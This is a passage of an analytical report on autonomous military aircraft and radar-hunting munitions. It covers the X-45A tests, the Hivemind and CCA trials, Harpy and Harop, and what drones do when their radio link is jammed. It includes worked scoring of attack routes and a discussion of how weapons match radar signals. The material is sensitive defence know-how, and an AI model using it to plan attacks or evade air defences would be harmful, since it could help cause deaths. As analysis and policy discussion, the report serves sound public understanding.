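| Decision | What goes in | What comes out | If it is wrong | Have machines done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the aircraft? | Satellite signals, motion sensors, maps | Position, height, speed | A later reading can correct it | Yes, in everyday service |
| What is around it? | Its own sensors, reports from other aircraft, earlier intelligence | A list of objects and positions | A second look can correct it | Yes, in everyday service |
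| Is any of it a threat? | Radio signals, appearance, behaviour, known sites | A label, ideally with a degree of confidence | Correctable until the aircraft attacks or comes within range of a missile | Yes, in defensive weapons; on the X-45A, with simulated threats |
| Go round or go on? | Threats, fuel, time, value of the target | A route | A needless detour costs fuel; flying on may cost the aircraft | Yes, on the X-45A, around simulated sites |
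| Which aircraft does what? | Each one's position, weapons and fuel | A task for each aircraft | The group can swap tasks while fuel and weapons last | Yes, on two X-45As |
| Attack or not? | All of the above, orders, forbidden targets | A weapon release, or none | Nobody can undo a hit; a missed chance may return | Yes, in some weapons; on the X-45A a pilot decided |
| Did it work? | Pictures of the target, signals that stop or continue | A second attack, or the next task | Another look can correct it, if somebody takes one | On the X-45A, in simulation only |
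| Go home? | Fuel, damage, weapons left | Return, continue or land elsewhere | Turning back early wastes the mission; turning back late can lose the aircraft | Flying back and landing, yes |

Early mistakes carry over into later decisions. If an aircraft's estimate of its own position is off by 500 metres, it will place every radar it detects about 500 metres from where the radar is. A bomb aimed at those coordinates will miss by about as much, even if every later step works correctly. The planning software cannot detect the error unless another source gives it a conflicting position.

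Damage assessment is often difficult because a radar that goes silent after an attack may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. Russian planners confused the two in Ukraine, and software that counts a silent radar as destroyed would make the same mistake faster.

### How planning software weighs a route

Planning software compares routes by scoring each one. Suppose a mobile launcher is worth 100 points to the commander and the aircraft is worth 40. On the direct route, the aircraft has an 80% chance of arriving, and the launcher has a 90% chance of still being there. The expected gain is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 points. The expected loss, from a 20% chance of losing the aircraft, is 40 × 0.2, or 8 points, so the route scores 64.

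A detour is safer but slower. The aircraft has a 95% chance of arriving, but only a 70% chance of finding the launcher still in place. The expected gain is 66.5 points and the expected loss is 2, so the detour scores 64.5. With these numbers, the two routes score almost the same.

The better route depends on how much the commander values the aircraft. At 20 points, the direct route scores 68 and the detour 65.5. At 100 points, the detour scores 61.5 and the direct route 52. The same software with the same map therefore sends a cheap, expendable drone straight in and an expensive one the long way round. The choice of route seems technical, but it depends on a person's judgement of what the aircraft and the target are worth.

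It also rests on estimates that may be poor. If the true chance of surviving the direct route is 90% instead of 80%, its score at the original values rises from 64 to 77. That matters far more than halving the value of the aircraft did. Nobody knows such probabilities accurately for a defence that has moved since it was last photographed, so the software's scores, given to one decimal place, are more precise than the estimates justify.

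The planner usually treats fuel as a limit, rejecting any route that would not let the aircraft return with some in reserve. Within that limit, fuel burned on a detour cannot be used to wait near the target or try again. A one-way attack drone needs no fuel for a return flight, so it has more routes to choose from.

Designers can handle forbidden targets in two ways. They can have the software subtract points for attacking near a hospital, but a valuable enough target will then outweigh the penalty. Or they can exclude such attacks however valuable the target, which is what most people would take "off-limits" to mean. Even then, the exclusion protects only what the software correctly recognises as forbidden.

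Real planners compare many more routes and repeat the calculation as reports come in. With several aircraft, they also have to score combinations of aircraft and targets. The nearest aircraft may be the wrong one to send if it has only one weapon left and that weapon is needed for another target.

### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can write the software's responses as fixed rules. For example, if a new threat covers the planned route, the software calculates a way round it, and if that would use the fuel reserve, it refers the decision to the pilot. Testers can read these rules and predict what the software will do. But the software follows the rules exactly as written, even in situations their authors never thought of.

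With learned behaviour, the engineers instead build a simulator and a way of scoring results. The software flies a very large number of simulated missions, and a training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. It may learn manoeuvres no engineer would have written down, and it can cope with combinations of events too numerous to list. But nobody can tell from inspecting the trained software what it will do in a new situation. Its behaviour is also fitted to the simulator, which differs from the real world in ways the engineers may not know about.

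Many designs can combine trained components with fixed rules. For instance, a trained component might propose a manoeuvre, while fixed rules block any that would take the aircraft below a minimum height or into a forbidden area.

Company descriptions seldom make clear whether software follows fixed rules or has learned its behaviour. The American firm Shield AI makes Hivemind, the software used in most of the recent American trials. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) contrasts Hivemind with traditional autopilots that "simply follow preplanned routes". Hivemind can reroute and respond to unexpected conditions. Software built entirely from fixed rules can also reroute, so the contrast does not establish how much of Hivemind's behaviour is learned. Rerouting is also not new, since the X-45A did it in 2005.

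### The X-45A

Boeing began its unmanned combat aircraft programme in 1998. The following year the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose the company to build two X-45As and a control station. The aircraft were scaled-down demonstrators for suppressing enemy air defences, which air forces consider one of the most dangerous missions. The programme later became Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS) and expanded to include the Navy.

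The first X-45A flew in May 2002 and the second in November. In April 2004, one of them hit a ground target with an inert 250-pound guided bomb. That August, a single pilot on the ground controlled both aircraft in flight for the first time.

Air Force Test Center's *February 4, 2005* (2021) describes the 50th flight, in which the two aircraft went separately to an exercise area. There they identified two threats that were not in the plan, planned their attacks and jointly "destroyed" them. The centre says that ground pilots took the higher-level decisions while the aircraft handled the mechanical flying. This understates the software's role, since by the centre's own account it also identified the threats and planned the attacks.

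Flight 52 tested the choice between flying around a threat and continuing on course. One X-45A climbed to 29,000 feet and entered the test range, where testers switched on several simulated missile sites. According to Boeing, the aircraft planned its own route to stay out of their lethal range. It then attacked its priority target, carried out a simulated damage assessment and flew home. A pilot-operator managed the aircraft throughout.

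Staying out of a missile's lethal range is easier in a test than in war. Testers choose the simulated missile's range and can make sure the aircraft's software has the right figure. In war, a battery may carry a newer missile or be somewhere no sensor has detected it. Flight 52 showed that the software could plan a sensible route in the air from good information about threats, but it did not test the software with bad information.

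#### The graduation exercise

Flights 63 and 64 put the pieces together. Boeing called this the aircraft's most challenging simulated mission, and it ran as follows.

Both aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their software worked out the best route through a 30-by-60-mile "area of action", which they entered only after the pilot on the ground approved the plan. Their task was to destroy ground radars and missile launchers before the launchers could fire. People had identified these targets in advance, so the aircraft were not searching for targets of their own.

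The testers then introduced an unplanned threat, which the aircraft manoeuvred to avoid. The software compared the two aircraft by position, weapons and fuel, and assigned the higher-priority target to the one better placed to attack it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* identifies this target as the unplanned threat, a missile site. The pilot authorised the attack, and the aircraft simulated dropping its weapons. The pair attacked a second simulated target and returned to base.

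Neither Boeing nor the museum explains how the software weighed position against weapons and fuel. With two aircraft and one new target, a person could solve the problem by hand. If each aircraft takes one target, there are two ways to assign two targets to two aircraft, but 40,320 ways to assign eight targets to eight aircraft. A planner also has to reassign the targets each time an aircraft is lost.

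A DARPA statement carried by DefenceTalk adds that the aircraft's tasks included "determining which targets were off-limits and which had the highest priority". The software may have checked each object against a list that people had loaded before the flight, which is simple and reliable if the list is right. Or it may have recognised protected objects for itself, which would have been remarkable in 2005. The first reading is much more likely because people had picked out the targets beforehand.

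In Boeing's account, the pilot gave consent twice, for the route and for the attack. In between, the aircraft evaded the threat and divided up the work without waiting for permission. This division of decisions is reasonable, because the pilot could still reverse everything the software had decided when it requested consent to attack. However, Boeing mentions only one authorisation to attack and leaves unclear whether the pilot approved the attack on the second target separately.

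The X-45A programme flew real aircraft with real onboard software, but the missile sites, the damage and the bombs in the final exercise were simulated, and nobody shot at the aircraft. The programme is good evidence that software could plan, replan and divide work between two aircraft more than 20 years ago. It provides almost no evidence of how many such aircraft would survive against a working air defence, although a Boeing manager predicted after flight 52 that the planned successor, the X-45C, would be "highly survivable".

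### Why the Air Force left in 2006

The Air Force, the programme's main customer, withdrew within months of the graduation exercise, mostly because of the aircraft's size and range. *Air Force Magazine*, as quoted in *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006) on Military.com, reported that the service wanted a larger, faster unmanned bomber that could fly very long distances and wait in the target area with "a good-sized bomb load". The X-45C was designed to carry 4,500 pounds of weapons to a combat radius of about 1,200 nautical miles, which is respectable for a fighter but modest for a bomber.

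A Navy captain told Military.com that his service, by contrast, wanted the aircraft for reconnaissance inside defended airspace and, later, for supporting ground troops. A fairly small, fast, medium-range aircraft suited both jobs. A single programme was unlikely to satisfy both services for long.

The programme's funding and management were also unsettled before the decision. Congress cut the Air Force's funding for it by almost half in the 2005 budget, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In December 2004 the Defense Secretary's office moved the funds from DARPA to the Air Force. According to *Who Killed the Killer Drone Redux* (2006), the Pentagon gave the programme to a joint Air Force and Navy office in November 2005 and scheduled a fly-off between the X-45C and Northrop Grumman's X-47B. Three months later it told the Navy to take over alone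 and redirected the Air Force's share to a "next-generation long-range strike" programme.

Pentagon slides by Weatherington (2006), in *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, present this as a change of direction within a growing commitment to unmanned aircraft. That year's defence review turned J-UCAS into a carrier-based aircraft that could refuel in the air, and projected that about 45% of the future long-range strike force would be unmanned. The Air force's plans seem to have moved towards crewed aircraft. Military.com's second article predicted a mixture of crewed and unmanned bombers, and the later *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* reports that the service turned to developing a new manned bomber. The Navy chose the X-47B in August 2007, which ended work on the X-45C.

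None of these explanations involves the decision software. The Air Force gave up an aircraft that was too small for the job it then had in mind, so the cancellation is not evidence that the X-45A's autonomy had failed.

### Navy target drones, December 2025

In recent trials, the US Navy has used the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone made by Kratos, as a cheap way to test software meant for later combat aircraft. In August 2025 the Navy and Shield AI used one to check that the company's Hivemind software could control the drone and perform basic manoeuvres.

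NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes the more ambitious test that followed on 11 December at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Hivemind flew two real BQM-177A drones under orders from a simulated F/A-18 fighter to defend assigned patrol positions. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered.

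In military simulation, a person normally flies a "virtual" aircraft in a simulator, while a computer controls "constructive" aircraft. ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* describes a virtual F-18 and constructive adversaries. If the terms had their usual meaning, a person gave the orders and software controlled the adversaries.

A Navy project leader called the December trial the first time that "we're flying a fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. That can only be a first for the Navy team, because the X-45As had already flown their missions in an area 60 miles long. The trial also differed in purpose from those missions, as it was a defensive patrol against other aircraft, with no ground radars or missile batteries to find. Neither account of the trial mentions a simulated shot. The Navy and Shield AI planned further development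 and fleet exercises for 2026 and beyond.

### Avoiding radio threats, February to July 2026

A trial by Shield AI and L3Harris, an American defence electronics company, is more relevant to air defences. It combined Hivemind with L3Harris's DiSCO system, which merges reports of radio signals sent by several unmanned aircraft into one picture. The trial covered an early part of the chain, working out what is around the aircraft and where it is safe to fly.

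The companies first tried this in February in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which runs real equipment against a simulated world. Defence Leaders' *L3Harris and Shield AI Demonstrate Autonomous Electronic Warfare System* explains that DiSCO built the picture of the signals and Hivemind used it to identify safe areas and manoeuvre the aircraft. L3Harris (2026) announced the simulation on 11 March as a "first-of-its-kind integration" in which unmanned systems responded to threats "in real time without human intervention".

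A flight test followed within months. On 16 July, Shield AI (2026) reported that Hivemind had flown on Green Wolf, an L3Harris unmanned aircraft, over a live test range. Defence Leaders had misidentified Green Wolf as a ground vehicle. According to COTS Journal's *L3Harris and Shield AI Complete Autonomous Electronic Warfare Flight Test*, the software used the threat data to reroute the unmanned aircraft following behind.

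The tests add to what the X-45A flights showed, because one aircraft's discovery changed the route of others. All these accounts come from the two companies, though, and they give no count of missed signals, false alarms or failed runs. "Without human intervention" also needs careful reading, because the response the companies describe in detail is a change of route. Machines were already making such decisions in 2005, and a person can usually reverse them. Defence Leaders suggests that such systems could one day suppress radar networks, but the tests did not demonstrate this.

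### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force has gone further than the Navy because it is flying the aircraft it means to use. It chose General Atomics to build the YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril to build the YFQ-44A, also called Fury. It buys the decision software separately, under a common standard that lets one program run on several types of aircraft.

In a single flight in February, the YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own software, Lattice, and completed test tasks with both, as reported in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Two identical aircraft may therefore make different decisions if they run different software, and an update may change how an aircraft decides. The Air Force gains competition between suppliers and faster upgrades, but one software program's record does not guarantee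 how the next will perform.

Crewed fighters first flew beside both types in the summer, without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of one YFQ-44A by giving it "high-level tactical directives", according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The drone's software carried out the directives with real manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

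On 26 October two of Anduril's aircraft flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first formation flight by collaborative combat aircraft. Shield AI's Hivemind flew them through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, a report in a Greek aviation magazine, regards the flight as a step from single autonomous aircraft to aircraft that carry out tactical missions together. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, published on 10 November, relies on Shield AI's own account of the flight.

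The October flight was less of an advance on the X-45A than the word "first" suggests. Two X-45As coordinated attacks in 2005, against stationary simulated missile sites. The 2026 pair practised against aircraft, which are harder targets in some respects because they move and react. The 2026 jets were also close to production standard, whereas the X-45A was a demonstrator not intended for combat. But the reported tactics were for air combat, so the flight adds little to what the X-45A had already shown about attacking ground defences.

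More independent evidence may come from the Air Force's own testing. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes a programme in which the manufacturers do the development tests, Edwards evaluates the aircraft independently, and an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada assesses how to use them. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that the aircraft would join an exercise called Emerald Flag. More can go wrong in a large exercise than in a demonstration with two aircraft, so it would be a better test if the Air Force publishes the results.

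### Who would decide to fire

It is on record that the pilot on the ground made the decision to fire for the X-45A. Who makes it for the aircraft's successors is less clear. The YFQ-44A can evidently release weapons, since an Air Force photograph in D'Urso's article shows one after a live-fire test over the Mojave Desert, but the caption does not identify who gave the order to fire or how.

In June, Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract to make several aircraft work together "under human supervision". The phrase could mean that the supervisor must approve each attack, as the X-45A's pilot did, or that the aircraft attack on their own while the supervisor watches and can stop them. The second arrangement would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons under the American directive. The announcement does not specify which arrangement the Air Force has bought, and the Air Force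 may want to be able to switch between them.

Which decisions the software makes will depend largely on how pilots word their orders. If an F-22 pilot tells a drone to attack a particular aircraft, the pilot has chosen the target and the software works out how to reach it. If the pilot tells it to defend an area, as the simulated F/A-18 told the Navy's drones in December, the software may have to decide which of the aircraft entering that area to attack. No weapon was involved in December, but with live missiles and no further approval, an order to defend an area would turn the same drone, running the same software, into an autonomous weapon system under the directive's definition.

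## Weapons that choose radar targets by themselves

Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the 1980s, searches an area for transmitting radars and can attack one without human approval. It comes up in most debates about autonomous weapons, partly because there are few other examples.

### How Harpy works

Before launch, the crew sets the area Harpy will search and the radar signals it will look for. Harpy flies to the area and circles, comparing the signals it receives with its list. When it finds a match, it dives on the source. If the radar goes silent, Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling. IAI advertises Harpy as "fully autonomous" and suitable for launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

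Published figures for how long the weapon can search differ widely. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) gives the maker's figure of nine hours, while Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives two and a half.

In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2023) list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy. They also note that IAI later developed a data link that lets a person designate the target, so not every Harpy necessarily attacks on its own. Bode and Watts cite the ICRC's view that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded such weapons in autonomous mode. Several states have therefore bought weapons that can choose their own targets, but there is much less evidence that they have used them that way.

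### A homing missile and Harop

A homing missile fired at a known radar also follows the radar's signal, and the crew usually cannot recall it, but a person has already selected that radar. The American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, according to Brookings, so the situation at the target has little time to change. A commander who launches Harpy, however, approves an attack on whatever matching radar it finds, possibly hours later.

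Suppose that each hour there is a 2% chance that something will happen near a radar that would have changed the commander's mind, such as a column of refugees stopping beside it. The chance is then about 0.15% over four and a half minutes and about 17% over nine hours. The 2% is invented, and Harpy may find a target long before its fuel runs out, but the risk grows with search time whatever the true hourly chance is.

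Harop, Harpy's larger successor, has a camera and a data link. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, says the weapon can find and identify targets and plan its own attack route, but it also specifies a "man-in-the-loop attack", which the operator can abort. The operator can also attack a radar that is switched off, since the camera does not need a radar signal.

Harop's operator needs a working link to approve an attack, whereas Harpy needs no link but can attack only what its receiver detects. IAI's Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, can reportedly attack a transmitting radar by itself or let an operator guide it by camera to a silent target, so the human role may change from one attack to the next.

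### Why a radar is the easiest target to delegate

A radar has to transmit to work, and its transmissions have measurable properties such as frequency. Software can compare these properties with a stored list. This is much simpler than recognising a vehicle in a photograph, where the angle, the light or a camouflage net may change how the vehicle looks. Engineers can also write the comparison as a fixed rule that testers can read.

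A radar that guides missiles has hardly any civilian use. Bode and Watts, who are critical of autonomous targeting, accept that software may reasonably treat an armoured fighting vehicle as military, because civilians seldom drive one. They do not accept this for a bridge, which is a military target only in some circumstances, or for a person. A missile-guidance radar seems at least as clear a case as an armoured vehicle.

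The transmission is also evidence that somebody is operating the radar, so a transmitting fire-control radar is probably part of a working defence, whereas a parked tank may be abandoned. If the crew switches the radar off, the attacking force may still have suppressed the defence.

### What the signal does not reveal

A radar signal contains no information about who is near the radar. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, made this point about ordinary homing missiles in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that nobody supervises the missile once it is in flight, and "maybe that radar is on top of a school" or a hospital. Somebody could at least check the site before firing a homing missile, but Harpy's crew may not know which site to check.

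A radar's signal may not show everything the radar is used for. Some long-range surveillance radars serve both air defence and civil air traffic control, and destroying one could endanger airliners. A commander can reduce this risk by listing only the signals of fire-control radars, but Harpy would then not attack the surveillance radars that give the network its early warning.

A radar's type does not establish who owns it. Russia and Ukraine both entered the 2022 war with Soviet-designed air defence systems, so a weapon that recognised only the model could attack the wrong side's battery. A commander can reduce this risk by keeping the search area well away from friendly and neutral radars, but only if the commander knows where they are.

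Finally, the signal may come from a decoy, a transmitter built to imitate a radar. Attacking a decoy wastes a munition, and could also harm people if the defender has put the decoy near them. A camera might help an operator recognise it, though a good decoy may fool the operator too.

These gaps all concern the radar's surroundings and purpose. A better receiver might identify the radar model more reliably, but it would not detect a nearby school. The commander has to account for such things when choosing the area and time, and that information may be out of date when Harpy attacks.

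### Tacit Rainbow

The United States spent the 1980s developing a similar weapon, the AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow. Bombers and fighters were to launch these small jet-powered missiles in swarms ahead of the main attack, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Each missile would fly to a set area, search for radars on its target list and attack any it found.

The idea came partly from the Vietnam War, in which North Vietnamese crews defeated radar-seeking missiles by switching their radars off and on. Tacit Rainbow was meant to wait, as long as its fuel lasted, for a silent radar to start transmitting again. While it waited, the defender could either transmit and risk losing the radar or stay silent and let the bombers through.

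The Defense Secretary cancelled the programme in December 1990. The museum attributes this to the budget, but the programme had many other problems. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) puts the expected cost of the whole programme at about $4 billion. The Air Force began full-scale development in 1981 but did not issue a clear statement of what it needed until 1985, and it was still preparing its first cost-effectiveness study in 1990. Northrop, the contractor, was to finish development by July 1983 for about $111 million. By the end of 1989, it expected to exceed a revised limit of $372 million by $100 million.

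The Navy had withdrawn that April. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) also reports that the missile was unreliable in tests and that the Air Force had not flight-tested the version it intended to produce.

These problems do not include doubts about letting a missile choose its target. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the seeker software had passed its qualification and reliability tests. The auditors were examining management, so they might not have recorded such doubts even if officers had them. But the delays, costs and test failures are enough to explain the cancellation, so Tacit Rainbow is poor evidence that the American military rejected autonomous attack on principle.

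### Scharre's question

In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre asked why there were not more such weapons if they were useful and the technology was old. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found only one weapon in service, Harpy, that searched a wide area and attacked by itself. By contrast, many countries had built automatic defences that protect vehicles against incoming rockets.

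One answer is that few forces need such a weapon. Scharre's example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s and withdrew in the 1990s. It was designed to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but the crews had no good way to find out where to fire it. If they had known where the ships might be, they could have used an ordinary homing missile. A searching weapon is useful mainly when its owner knows only roughly where the target is. This is often the case with mobile air defences, especially if the weapon can search for hours, so this answer is weaker for Harpy than for the anti-ship missile. But many states do not expect to attack a serious air defence network.

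Cost might be another reason, though probably more the cost of development than the price of each weapon. The Federation of American Scientists gives an estimated price of $200,000 for a production Tacit Rainbow, which is small compared with the price of the aircraft it was supposed to protect. Development cost much more. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because states could avoid the development cost by buying Harpy, and several did.

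Scharre gives more weight to trust and command. An officer who releases a searching weapon has to trust its software to recognise the target and take account of everything that matters about the situation. A mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops, or escalate a conflict. The weapon may also miss its target and be wasted, and it is expensive. With a data link, the operator can redirect the weapon or call it off, so Scharre expects armed forces to prefer a link wherever they can keep one working.

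The designs he describes mostly support him. The United States developed a searching munition called LOCAAS in the 1990s but never deployed it, and a later version added human control. IAI followed Harpy with Harop. But cameras and data links were improving over the same years, so manufacturers may have added operators partly because the technology allowed it, not only because their customers distrusted the software.

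Little need and officers' preference for keeping control of attacks therefore explain more than cost does. Distrust of the software is probably a weaker reason with radars than with other targets, because a listed signal is comparatively easy to recognise. Officers may trust Harpy to find a radar and still want to decide whether to attack it at that moment.

### What has changed since 2020

Harpy is no longer the only weapon of its kind. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang went into production in late 2019. Some writers call it a near-copy of Harpy, but its makers call the resemblance a coincidence. Watts and Bode report that 104 were due to be delivered by 2025 and that the weapon may be able to attack radars without direct supervision. They list a camera among its sensors but write in their companion report that it has none, so it is uncertain how much an operator could see. Taiwan has an obvious use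 for such a weapon because China's air defences are so large. This fits the view that most other states have had little need for one.

Loitering munitions in general have spread much faster. Nearly 24 states were producing them by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017 (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering munitions*). Most manufacturers say these weapons require a person's approval to attack, so the growth is mainly in operator-directed weapons like Harop.

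Brookings uses the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh to illustrate the value of "expendable radar-seeking drones". But Azerbaijan's Harops were designed for an operator to direct, so the war adds little to the case for autonomous attack.

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's Tripoli government had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating troops in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. But as Bode and Watts point out, the panel did not say explicitly whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode, or whether its attacks killed anyone. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the weapon attacks without an operator.

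The war in Ukraine has probably changed the military argument most. Scharre expected armed forces to keep a person in contact with the weapon, but Russian jamming often cuts that contact. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can now complete an attack if they lose their link in the last kilometre. He also described munitions that could search for a Russian tank using software trained to recognise one in camera images. Only this second kind would select its own targets, as Harpy does, and tanks are harder to recognise than the radars Harpy attacks.

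States built few such weapons while they could usually keep an operator in contact, which partly answers Scharre's puzzle. Heavy jamming, which can cut that contact, has given them a stronger reason to build more. They have the same reason to build weapons that attack tanks and trucks, so the old radar-hunting weapons matter as a precedent.

### Do these weapons set a bad precedent?

Bode and Watts catalogue 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. Three are mainly for use against radars, eight against armoured vehicles and 13 against people or unarmoured vehicles. Fourteen can carry anti-personnel warheads, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation, and at least eight are described, in advertisements or elsewhere, as having software that recognises targets or other objects.

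They argue that states came to accept reduced human control through use, without openly debating it. Harpy attacked a narrow class of military equipment, but later munitions extended automated functions to more kinds of target and to cities. Even where an operator still approves each attack, that person may be under fire, short of time and inclined to accept whatever the software suggests. Human control may then be largely nominal. They believe these practices have set "problematic precedents" for how little control is acceptable.

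The catalogue is good evidence that the range of targets has widened, but it does not show how often machines choose them. Bode and Watts selected the 24 systems partly for their prominence and included some that never entered service, so the figure of 14 out of 24 cannot be used to estimate the proportion in the world's arsenals. Much of their information comes from manufacturers, who often exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers. STM advertised autonomous and manual modes for the Kargu-2 until the panel's report appeared, then began to stress human control. Bode and Watts think the technology probably did not change. They also concede that armed forces do not appear to be using current loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

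The history from Harpy to Harop also weakens part of Bode and Watts's argument. As the range of targets widened, manufacturers put an operator back in charge of the attack. The 1990 precedent has not been very strong so far, since it led mostly to weapons with more human control. Bode and Watts could reply that the software often still allows these weapons to attack alone, and that a force losing a war may decide to use that ability.

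Horowitz, though not replying to them directly, views responsibility differently. He told Schneider that around 40 armed forces have long used autonomous weapons such as ships' close-in guns, often with simple, predictable software. In his view, a trained commander decides where to use such a weapon and answers for the result, just as with a homing missile. Commanders also have good reason to reject weapons that do not work, since their own lives may depend on them. Scharre similarly argues that the strictest proposed standards of human control, which require full awareness of the target area and time to deliberate, would ban almost every weapon since the catapult if applied literally.

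This reply is persuasive for a short search over an uninhabited area for one type of fire-control radar. The function is narrow, testers can examine the rule, and the commander can know most of what the signal does not show. The reply becomes less persuasive as the search gets longer, as more civilians are present, or if a trained image classifier replaces the list of signals. Horowitz's argument rests on long experience with simple software, so it does not automatically apply to software that recognises tanks.

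The two sides may be closer on practical limits than on principle. Bode and Watts recommend restricting how long and how widely these weapons may search, keeping autonomous ones out of populated areas, and confining them to objects that are military by nature. Harpy could meet all those conditions over an empty desert. But Bode and Watts also want a person to assess every specific target in real time, and under that condition Harpy would operate much like Harop.

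## Human approval and what happens when the radio link is lost

If a person has to assess each target in real time, as Bode and Watts want, that person needs a working radio link to the aircraft. Defenders jam such links, usually from near whatever they are protecting, while the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the target, just when the operator has to approve the attack. A hill or a faulty radio can also cut the link, but if that happens far from the target, the aircraft only has to fly home.

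The designer therefore has to decide before the flight what the aircraft will do if it can't reach a human. If the software needs human approval for every attack, the aircraft won't attack while the link is down. If the software attacks unless a supervisor objects, the aircraft can still attack, and jamming leaves it unsupervised.

### Four responses to a lost link

| Response | Value of the mission | Risk of a wrong attack | Chance to recall |
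|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | Lost, unless another aircraft takes over | None | Good, once the aircraft leaves the jammed area |
| Continue without attacking | Some, such as photographs | None | Only if the link returns |
| Attack only what a person authorised before the flight | High against fixed targets, lower against mobile ones | Grows with the age of the information and the size of the search area | None while the link is down |
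| Decide alone | Highest in principle, since it includes targets nobody expected | Highest, since nobody has considered the target | None while the link is down |

If aircraft must turn back when they lose the radio link, those that do cannot attack the wrong target, but a defender who learns of the rule can drive off a raid with jammers alone. Suppose seven of ten aircraft lose their links. Only three can attack under this rule, but all ten can if the seven have prior authorisation to attack without a link. If the information behind that authorisation is still right in nine cases out of ten, and nothing else fails, the seven will make on average 6.3 correct attacks and 0.7 wrong ones. A commander might accept that risk if a wrong attack would hit an empty field, but refuse it if the target launcher was last seen beside a block of flats.

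An aircraft that loses its link can continue without attacking, which makes most sense if it has another task. It can also wait for the link to return, but staying inside the defended area gives the defender more chances to fire. If an aircraft has a 10% chance of being lost in each engagement, about 27% of those that wait would be lost over three extra engagements.

Prior authorisation has a long history in the American forces. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Work, US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, explains that designers restricted weapons that search for targets to those in a stored library, and to a set area and search time. His examples suggest that where a weapon is used matters as much as its software. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979, released a torpedo at any submarine that matched its library. The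 risk of hitting the wrong target was very low, because there were no civilian vessels at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

LOCAAS, the searching munition that the United States never deployed, was meant to attack mobile missile launchers on land. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles. According to Work, it passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in longer searches over wider areas. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would also have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

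Real cases of machines deciding alone to attack are rare and poorly documented. Small Wars Journal relays a report that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal describes this as a one-off test and adds that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

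A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a less clear case. Ukrainian investigators believe that artificial intelligence chose the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage with the object-recognition code still readable. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that they found no antenna, so nobody could have called the drone off. But people had sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick out propane tanks. That is closer to prior authorisation than to the Bakhmut test. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall, so the deaths resulted from poor flying as well as the choice of target.

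Designers can combine these responses in one aircraft. After losing the link, it might attack a fixed radar on its list but only photograph a mobile launcher that nobody had approved as a target.

### A drone test in Sweden

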